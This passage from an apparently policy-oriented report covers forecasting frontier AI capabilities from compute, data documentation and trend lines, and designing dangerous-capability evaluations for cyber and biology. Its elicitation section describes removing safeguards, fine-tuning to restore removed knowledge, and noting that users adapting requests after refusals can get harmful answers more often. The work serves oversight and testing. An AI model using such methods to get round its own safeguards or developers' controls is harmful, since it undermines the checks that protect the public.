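| Laboratory protocols | 2 billion (0.01%) | 5.8 billion (0.01%) | 57.6 billion (0.1%) |
| Share of post-training compute spent on breaking into simulated networks | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Share spent on planning biology experiments | None | None | 30% |

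Both datasets are about 2.9 times as large as the last one. Run A's biological sequences grew by the same factor, from 20 to 58 billion tokens, so that increase reflects only the larger dataset. Its exploit code grew more than fourteenfold. The change in post-training also suggests more emphasis on hacking, and is probably more important, because the developer is spending 30% of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, on practice at breaking into networks, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

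Run B's training data has 58 times as many biological sequences as its predecessor's and 29 times as much text from laboratory protocols, and the training includes tasks in planning experiments. An official would want cybersecurity testers for run A and biologists for run B, and could book them before either model exists.

The official would also ask whether run A's records pair each flaw with a working attack or with the repair. A company building a defensive tool might choose repairs, though a model can learn about attacks from them too. For run B, the official would ask which organisms the sequences come from and whether the records describe what each gene does. A trillion tokens of crop genomes are less worrying than a much smaller collection on human viruses. The official should still consider the other field in each case. Run A's model, for example, was trained on nearly three times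 as many biological sequences as the previous model, with much more compute.

In the required filings, the two runs would look much more alike. Both EU notifications would give 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and both public summaries would have a tick beside "more than 10 trillion tokens". Run B's sequences might appear under "other", and the practice in breaking into networks might not appear at all.

### What the documents leave out

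The EU template does not require developers to give the exact mix of sources, and they have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that kind of data. If half of run A's text came from public datasets, a dataset of up to 864 billion tokens, thirty times the amount of exploit code in the run, could go unnamed. The template's section on removing illegal content also explicitly excludes the selection of data to increase a model's capability, which is what an official would most like to read about.

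The public documents also come late. A summary published on day 220, with the model's public release, describes pre-training data that the developer chose more than seven months earlier, and it appears after the tests are over. It can still serve as a baseline for comparison with the developer's next model. The template has space for links to earlier versions of the summary, and California requires developers to post new documentation before releasing a substantial modification, including one made by fine-tuning. To get warning about the current model, an authority needs the description before training, as Belfield proposes.

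A dataset summary can describe synthetic data by format without revealing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a dense scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A public summary could list the resulting material as synthetic educational text. The EU template covers which model generated the data but not what the data are about. If that model is one of the developer's own unreleased systems, a general description of it is enough. A student model could therefore learn a teacher model's chemistry skills without the student's summary mentioning chemistry.

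The template covers post-training in principle and mentions data from human and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, but it has no field for training environments, the subjects they cover or the compute used on them. Beam's developer trained one teacher model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another for safety, then combined the two through distillation. To understand what such a model was trained to do, a reader would need documentation of both teachers.

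Some dangerous abilities come from combining harmless sources. Software engineers routinely read network equipment manuals, programming tutorials and public bug reports, and no sensible filter would remove them. But a capable enough model could combine them to find a way into a company's network. Reading the documentation one category at a time can't reveal this risk, which grows as models get better at reasoning.

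Finally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a model trained without dangerous material **may still get it through online retrieval**. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such information when researchers gave it to them. The EU template's mandatory sections don't cover material that a model looks up while working, unless the model also learns from it. A clean dataset is therefore better evidence about what a model can do alone than about what it can do with a search engine.

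### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they publish, and 20 of these concern data. One data indicator covers the share of each subject area in the training data, which the comparison of runs A and B depends on. An indicator outside the data group covers whether the developer names the capabilities it optimised for in post-training. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave thirteen companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

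Training data was among the most opaque topics in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests that extensive disclosure can be commercially viable, although IBM mostly sells to other companies and isn't competing for the frontier. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other large developers averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model. This category includes which other models the developer built it from, so outsiders also could not trace skills inherited from those models.

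Publishing a model's weights doesn't ensure that its training data is well documented. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

Companies have two reasons not to describe their datasets in detail. Belfield notes that a dataset rivals don't know about is a commercial advantage, and that a detailed description could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The fear of lawsuits has little to do with safety, but it keeps the same information from safety officials. A confidential filing that covered only the four kinds of material above would avoid much of the conflict, since a count of exploit code or DNA sequences would be of little use to a novelist suing over copyright.

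Legal duties have so far produced little documentation from the largest companies. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five of the training-data summaries required by the EU in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They passed four, including those from Hugging Face and a Swiss public project, but found none from the leading developers. The duty had begun seven months earlier, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. In late August, within weeks of gaining that power, its AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An employee may be the only source of information about undocumented training environments, and the office has also opened a channel for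 whistleblowers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In California, companies have published only a little about their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's disclosure as a list of broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That list would fit almost any frontier model. Orr adds that even a more detailed list would not explain why a developer chose each source, and the reason is often the best clue to what the developer wants the model to do.

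xAI is trying to overturn the California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. If xAI wins, officials looking for signs of capability will lose very little that they have now, but California will find it harder to ask for the details they need.

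## Predicting capabilities from compute, smaller models and past trends

Researchers can use a training run's compute and data to estimate the model's average error on ordinary text quite accurately before training starts. This error is the most predictable measure of how good the model will be.

### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would have a loss of 0.69.

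Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their losses:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a writer's next word can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample of text. Raising N shrinks the second term and raising D shrinks the third, but with diminishing returns.

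The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The example run has 10^12 active parameters and 5.76 × 10^13 tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.034 + 0.058 ≈ 1.78

For a run with a tenth of the compute, with parameters and tokens each divided by the square root of ten, it is

1.69 + 0.050 + 0.080 ≈ 1.82

These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original results off a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give losses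 of 1.87 and 1.89 for the two runs, so the gap shrinks from about 0.04 to 0.03.

The 2022 paper recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this advice holds when the details of the analysis change. The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. The example run uses 57.6, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer would choose a higher ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. By the corrected formula, using the same compute for 1.7 trillion parameters and 34 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.001. An official who knows only the compute can therefore predict the loss almost as well as one who also knows how the developer divided it between parameters and tokens.

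The formula is less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original data well but predicted the losses of larger models poorly, with errors that grew with the gap in compute. The example run has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest models in the 2022 experiments and more than 100 times as many tokens. A developer would fit the constants to its own small models. Its loss figures would be comparable with another company's only if both measured loss on the same text.

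Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show which capabilities the model will have. A model with a loss of 1.82 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16.2%, and a larger model with a loss of 1.78 gives it 16.9%. These losses are averages over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to a working cyberattack, and that the larger model's loss on those tokens is 1 instead of 3, a large improvement. This would lower the overall loss by only 0.0002, about half a percent of the difference between the two models. The overall loss could also fall from 1.82 to 1.78 without any improvement on cyberattacks.

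### From loss to a test score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of computer code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. On the cluster in the example run, a training run that small would take about 14 minutes, so a developer can do many of them before committing to the full 100 days.

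OpenAI also predicted what share of the short programming problems in a test GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. But the method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives no curve to extend. It therefore can't be used for problems that no existing model can solve, which are the ones an official worries about most.

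Another task, Hindsight Neglect, shows how a trend can mislead. A model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was wise. The right answer depends on the odds, but the story includes a lucky or unlucky outcome that suggests the opposite answer. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome influenced their answers more. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction.

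### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a design similar to GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

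In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If the errors are independent, steady progress on single digits looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
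|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves gradually, while the right one seems to rise suddenly. Wei and colleagues similarly found that, on six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, the models' loss on the correct answers had been improving while the scores stayed close to chance. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared in tests where the model only chooses between categories and partial credit doesn't arise.

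Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two large multiple-choice tests with measures that change smoothly, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found another source of jumps in multiple-choice scores. A model that assigns the right answer a 40% probability will get the question wrong if it assigns 45% to one wrong answer, but right if it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over three wrong answers. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a careful choice of measure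 removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

The scoring argument doesn't settle the dispute, but it is useful for early warning. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so the harm to victims depends on the rate of complete attacks, shown in the right-hand column of the table. Testers can measure the success rate on individual steps, shown in the left-hand column, years earlier. If a model completes 80% of the steps and its predecessor completed 70%, the rate of complete attacks has risen from 3% to 11%, and testers can warn that a further rise to 95% of steps would bring it to about 60%.

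Testers can also look for rare successes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called PassUntil, which gives a model the same task repeatedly until it succeeds. A model that succeeds on average once in 2,000 attempts will almost certainly fail if given only ten, but 10,000 attempts should produce about five successes, enough to measure its success rate and track how the rate changes as models grow. The survey also describes simpler substitute tasks on which small models' results correlate with the later ability. It concludes that abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict than others, but not impossible to predict.

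### Using many models at once

Training a series of small models takes money and access to the developer's methods. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the benchmark scores of 77 existing public models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama models in several sizes. They looked for a few underlying numbers that would account for most of the differences in scores. A single number, a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

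Within each model family, the general capability score rose by the same amount each time compute doubled. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve, which starts near zero, climbs and levels off at the maximum, to relate these scores to results on harder tests. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results on agent tests, in which a system uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

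This helps an authority that has no access to a developer's small models. However, the strongest results come from using the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its scores on difficult ones. Those scores don't exist before training, so the forecaster has to estimate the general number from compute and assume the new model belongs to a known family. If the developer has changed its methods, the model may not fit that family's line.

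Other researchers have found task forecasts much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly as loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Small changes in experimental setup also affected the results. On a common-sense question test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which had used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

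These were small research models, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Even so, their result means a forecaster must check that a task has scaled predictably before extending its curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, adds that the choice of formula and fitting method can change the conclusion, and many papers don't report enough detail to repeat the fit.

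Reinforcement learning makes capabilities harder to predict, because its effect does not appear in pre-training loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to predict that effect, and used more than 400,000 chip-hours. It found that scores on practice problems follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, and that the early part of the curve predicted the result of a run of 100,000 chip-hours. But different training recipes level off at different scores, so a forecaster can't use one recipe's curve to predict another's results. The example run's lighter post-training, with half the chips for 60 days, would take 72 million chip-hours, 720 times as many as the longest run in that study.

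### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

A forecast can also concern the number of users instead of the size of the model. A dangerous answer that appears on average once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million. Popular models answer far more than a million queries every day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the dangerous answer, even if it never does so during the test. They look at how this probability grows among the worst queries as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst query in a typical 100 has a one-in-10^6 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it keeps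 falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the dangerous answer about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, and the method overestimated more often than it underestimated. It assumes that real users ask the same kinds of question as the testers. People who study a model's refusals and adapt their requests could get harmful answers much more often, which the researchers did not test. The method also needs a working model, so it is most useful between the end of training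 and public release.

### Agents and forecasts by date

The simplest forecasts of AI agents' capabilities use only release dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. Release date predicted the best models' scores better than training compute did when the method first predicted a measure of general ability and then used it to predict the scores. This may be because release date reflects better development methods as well as larger training runs. The two best methods were typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points, sometimes when forecasting only two months ahead.

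For their actual forecast, Pimpale and colleagues first predicted each future model's Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers users prefer, then used that rating to predict results on three agent tests. They made separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best published setups, because results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with their simple tools and 62% with the best ones.

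| Test | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setups | When the models will do very well, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

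The forecast for the software-repair test was slightly too high. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists among the test's milestones, scored 80.9% in November 2025. That is six points below the January forecast for the best setups, and within the method's usual error.

But the test itself was flawed, which no forecast of the score could have revealed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of these, or about 82, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%, unless its solutions happened to satisfy the faulty checks. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. The forecast was close to the published score, but it is hard to know how well either reflected the models' real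 skill.

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length rather than a percentage score. METR collects tasks of very different lengths and records how long skilled people take to do them. It gives the same tasks to a model several times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model has a horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, it would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish much faster.

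METR extrapolates by assuming that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time in days)

The forecast depends heavily on which past models it includes. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes, the faster trend would reach 16 hours in mid-April 2026 and the slower one in early October. In March 2026, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, earlier than both trends predicted. METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20%, which would make both predicted dates later. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16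 hours, so the method needs longer tasks to show whether the trend continues.

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute first estimated a doubling time of 8 months, then revised it to 4.7 months, and that newer models exceeded even the faster trend. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second, so a government that planned its defences around the first estimate would have about ten months less to prepare than it expected.

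Human judgement has not been a safe substitute for these curves. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Judging by recent benchmark scores, its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). Experts and trend lines have both tended to underestimate progress lately, though the software forecast above is an exception and the recent fast pace may not continue.

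### Why the general level is easier to forecast

Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen, who found that training compute could predict a model's average score over a large set of tasks but not its score on a single task. Much of the reason is that errors on individual tasks largely cancel in the average. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points on each of 40 tasks, and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of the average is typically wrong by 20 ÷ √40, or about 3 points.

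Surprises on single tasks stop cancelling out when something affects all the tasks together. Reasoning models improved on many tests at once, and GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 although it probably used less training compute. A forecast based on compute would therefore have been wrong about the general level of capability too. Such changes are less common than surprises on single tasks, and they show up soon after the first models using the new method appear.

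Forecasters can't extrapolate a new ability from past trends, because it has none. Average scores don't reveal it either, since they can rise because models improve a little at everything or because they learn to do one thing they couldn't do before. The forecast is therefore more useful alongside the data documentation. The forecast can suggest that the example model will be about a year ahead of its predecessor, and the thirtyfold increase in laboratory protocols in its training data suggests where to look for the improvement.

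### Making a forecast

The following procedure uses the example run, with invented test results. The developer files its notice in late January 2027, and an official wants to know how good the model will be at cyberattacks when post-training ends in August. The developer must begin further testing if the model reaches its alert threshold, a 50% time horizon of eight hours on cyber tasks.

1. **Choose a measure** that the test can still register if the model does better than expected, and that existing models don't fail completely. Here it is the time horizon, on a set of tasks that includes some lasting several days. Keep the tools and the number of attempts the same for every model.
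2. **Fit the past models, leaving out the latest.** The developer's models had horizons of 15 minutes in July 2025, 30 minutes in January 2026 and 75 minutes in July 2026. A straight line through the logarithms gives a doubling time of 5.2 months.
3. **Predict the model you left out.** The line gives 2.7 hours for the model of January 2027, which actually reached 4 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 after only six months.
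4. **Fit again with all the models and extend the line.** The doubling time falls to 4.5 months, and the forecast for August 2027 is 10.4 hours.
5. **Give an interval at least as wide as the error in step 3.** With four models and a longer gap, a factor of two in each direction is reasonable, which gives 5 to 21 hours. If the official treats this as an 80% interval, the chance of passing the alert threshold is about 70%.
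6. **Write down what would break the trend.** In this case it could be a new training method, a large increase in practice at breaking into networks, better tools for the model or a fault in the test. If the notice or the data documentation already mentions one of these, widen the interval now.
7. **Update during training.** Compare the developer's results from days 25, 50 and 75 with the forecast, allowing for the fact that post-training has not begun.

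A 70% chance is enough reason to reserve cybersecurity testers for August, even though the forecast gives only a task length, not what the model will do in that time.

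## Designing and running a dangerous-capability evaluation

A forecast or a change in the training data can show which field needs testing. Testers must then turn a general worry, such as that a model could help with cyberattacks, into tasks that the model can attempt and somebody can score.

### From a route to harm to a task

The work goes in this order:

1. Describe the route to harm as a list of stages that somebody would have to complete.
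2. Find the stage at which a model's help would raise the danger most.
3. Choose a safe task that stands for that stage.
4. Fix the scoring and the human comparison before anyone sees a result.
5. Elicit the model's best performance.
6. Run enough attempts to catch an ability that shows only occasionally.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examines the whole chain of a cyberattack, partly to find stages that existing tests neglect.

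Choosing which stage to test is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a novice must get through four stages and has a 90%, 50%, 5% and 60% chance at each. The chance of completing all four is 1.35%. A model that makes the first stage certain raises this only to 1.5%, but one that raises the third stage from 5% to 20% raises it to 5.4%. A model could therefore help a lot in a test of the first stage while barely improving the novice's overall chance of success. Testers rarely know the real probabilities, and they can misjudge which stages are hardest. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) measured whether a model helped people find information. While running the study, OpenAI learned that much of the information was already easy to find online, and that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back.

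The task has to resemble the dangerous stage without being dangerous itself. For example, testers can use a simulated company network or a harmless virus. OpenAI based each of its tasks on a different process and biological agent so that no participant would learn a complete method.

Deciding in advance how to score the results stops testers from choosing, even unconsciously, the analysis that gives the answer they expected. OpenAI measured several outcomes, so it used a stricter threshold for statistical significance. It found no significant effect, but notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome.

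The human comparison depends on the threat. If the worry is that a model helps people cause harm, testers compare people using the model with a similar group working without it. For a model that might cause harm by acting alone, they record how long skilled people take to do the same task.

The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds at a task once in 20 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row. Evaluators need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

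### A ladder from cheap tests to costly ones

Testers usually start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the results justify it. The table's costs for short tasks come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* and those for long tasks from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

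| Kind of test | Example | Cost | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Written questions about virology | Little beyond writing the questions | Whether anyone could put the answers to use |
| Short tasks | Capture-the-flag | About $10 per attempt on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens | Whether the model can join many steps together |
| Long agent tasks | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | About $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether it would work against real defences |
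| Trials with people | 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks | Almost 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time | Whether newer models or more skilled users would do better |

A quick test can be enough to clear a weak model. If the model can't answer the basic questions that a route to harm depends on, there is little point in spending eight weeks finding out whether it helps people in a laboratory. This works only if the tester has brought out the model's best performance and an attacker couldn't easily get the missing knowledge elsewhere.

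A high score on the same test doesn't show that a strong model is dangerous, because the knowledge is only one of several things an attacker needs. A model with a high success rate on single steps may still be unable to finish a long attack, as the earlier ten-step example showed.

Two biology studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help novices, and their results were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work by hand in a laboratory and found no significant improvement in how many finished the main tasks. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so the laboratory setting may not explain the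 whole gap. Still, the first study alone would have led readers to expect a much larger benefit in the laboratory.

Quick tests also stop being informative when every new model gets nearly everything right. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on the company's short network-attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. The short tasks alone could not have shown that limit.

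### Getting the model's best performance

An attacker may spend months learning to get the most out of a model, while testers may have two weeks. Testers who accept the model's first answers will underestimate its capabilities. They can narrow the gap through elicitation, which means drawing out more of what the model can do by using prompts, tools, extra computation, repeated attempts, fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

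Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the gains from such techniques on a common scale:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. With a gain of 5, the model from the example run would perform on the task like one trained with 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would take one day on the same cluster.

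The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' results, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Still, they show why it is not enough to test a model only as it leaves training.

**Prompts and tools** produced some of the largest gains. On many tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results as much as using more than 9 times the training compute. On questions of fact, mathematics and dates, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat one trained with about 20 times the compute. Developers now train models to reason and use tools, so a tester in 2026 starts with much of this gain already in place. The tester still has to fit the tools to the task. An agent that attacks a network needs a command line and a way to keep track of its work over many hours. One common method is compaction,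 in which the model summarises the earlier part of its record when it gets too long.

**Extra computation** is the best-measured source of gains in current models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token limits than usual and let the models submit answers up to 999 times.

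| Test | Highest usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Gain from the extension, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
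| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. They also varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In the table, more tokens did almost nothing for medical advice, while a chance to resubmit helped on all five tests.

Computation has a large effect on results in cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the estimated time horizon, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that worry officials most.

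A tester can check whether the limit is high enough by looking at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

and treat less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as levelling off. Suppose a model scores 38% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million. The growth is 2 ÷ 0.301, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the model would probably do better with more. The tester should report 40% as a lower bound.

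Cost also limits how long an attempt is worth running. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, each success costs $200. If a longer attempt costs $10 and works 10% of the time, each success costs $100. If a $20 attempt works 12% of the time, each success costs $167. The $10 attempt is the best value for an attacker with little money, but a government testing for a well-funded attacker should allow longer attempts, since that attacker might be willing to pay $167 per success.

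**Repeated attempts** can raise a model's score more when it is told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software gave this feedback, but only 9 when it didn't. The feedback in a test should match what someone would get when carrying out the threat being tested. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so an agent in a cyber test should know too. Somebody following advice on a biology experiment may learn of a mistake only days later, so a test that instantly confirms correct answers would overstate the model's usefulness.

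The scoring rule also affects solve rates. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most tests. Counting any right submission suits tasks where an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, such as opening a locked file.

**Fine-tuning** can restore knowledge that a developer removed, as it partly did with Evo 2, or improve a skill that ordinary training neglected. Testers should assume that somebody will try this on an open-weight model. Fine-tuning a closed model during testing shows what a thief could do with the weights. The fine-tuning should use tasks similar to those in the test but never the test itself, or the result will measure memorization.

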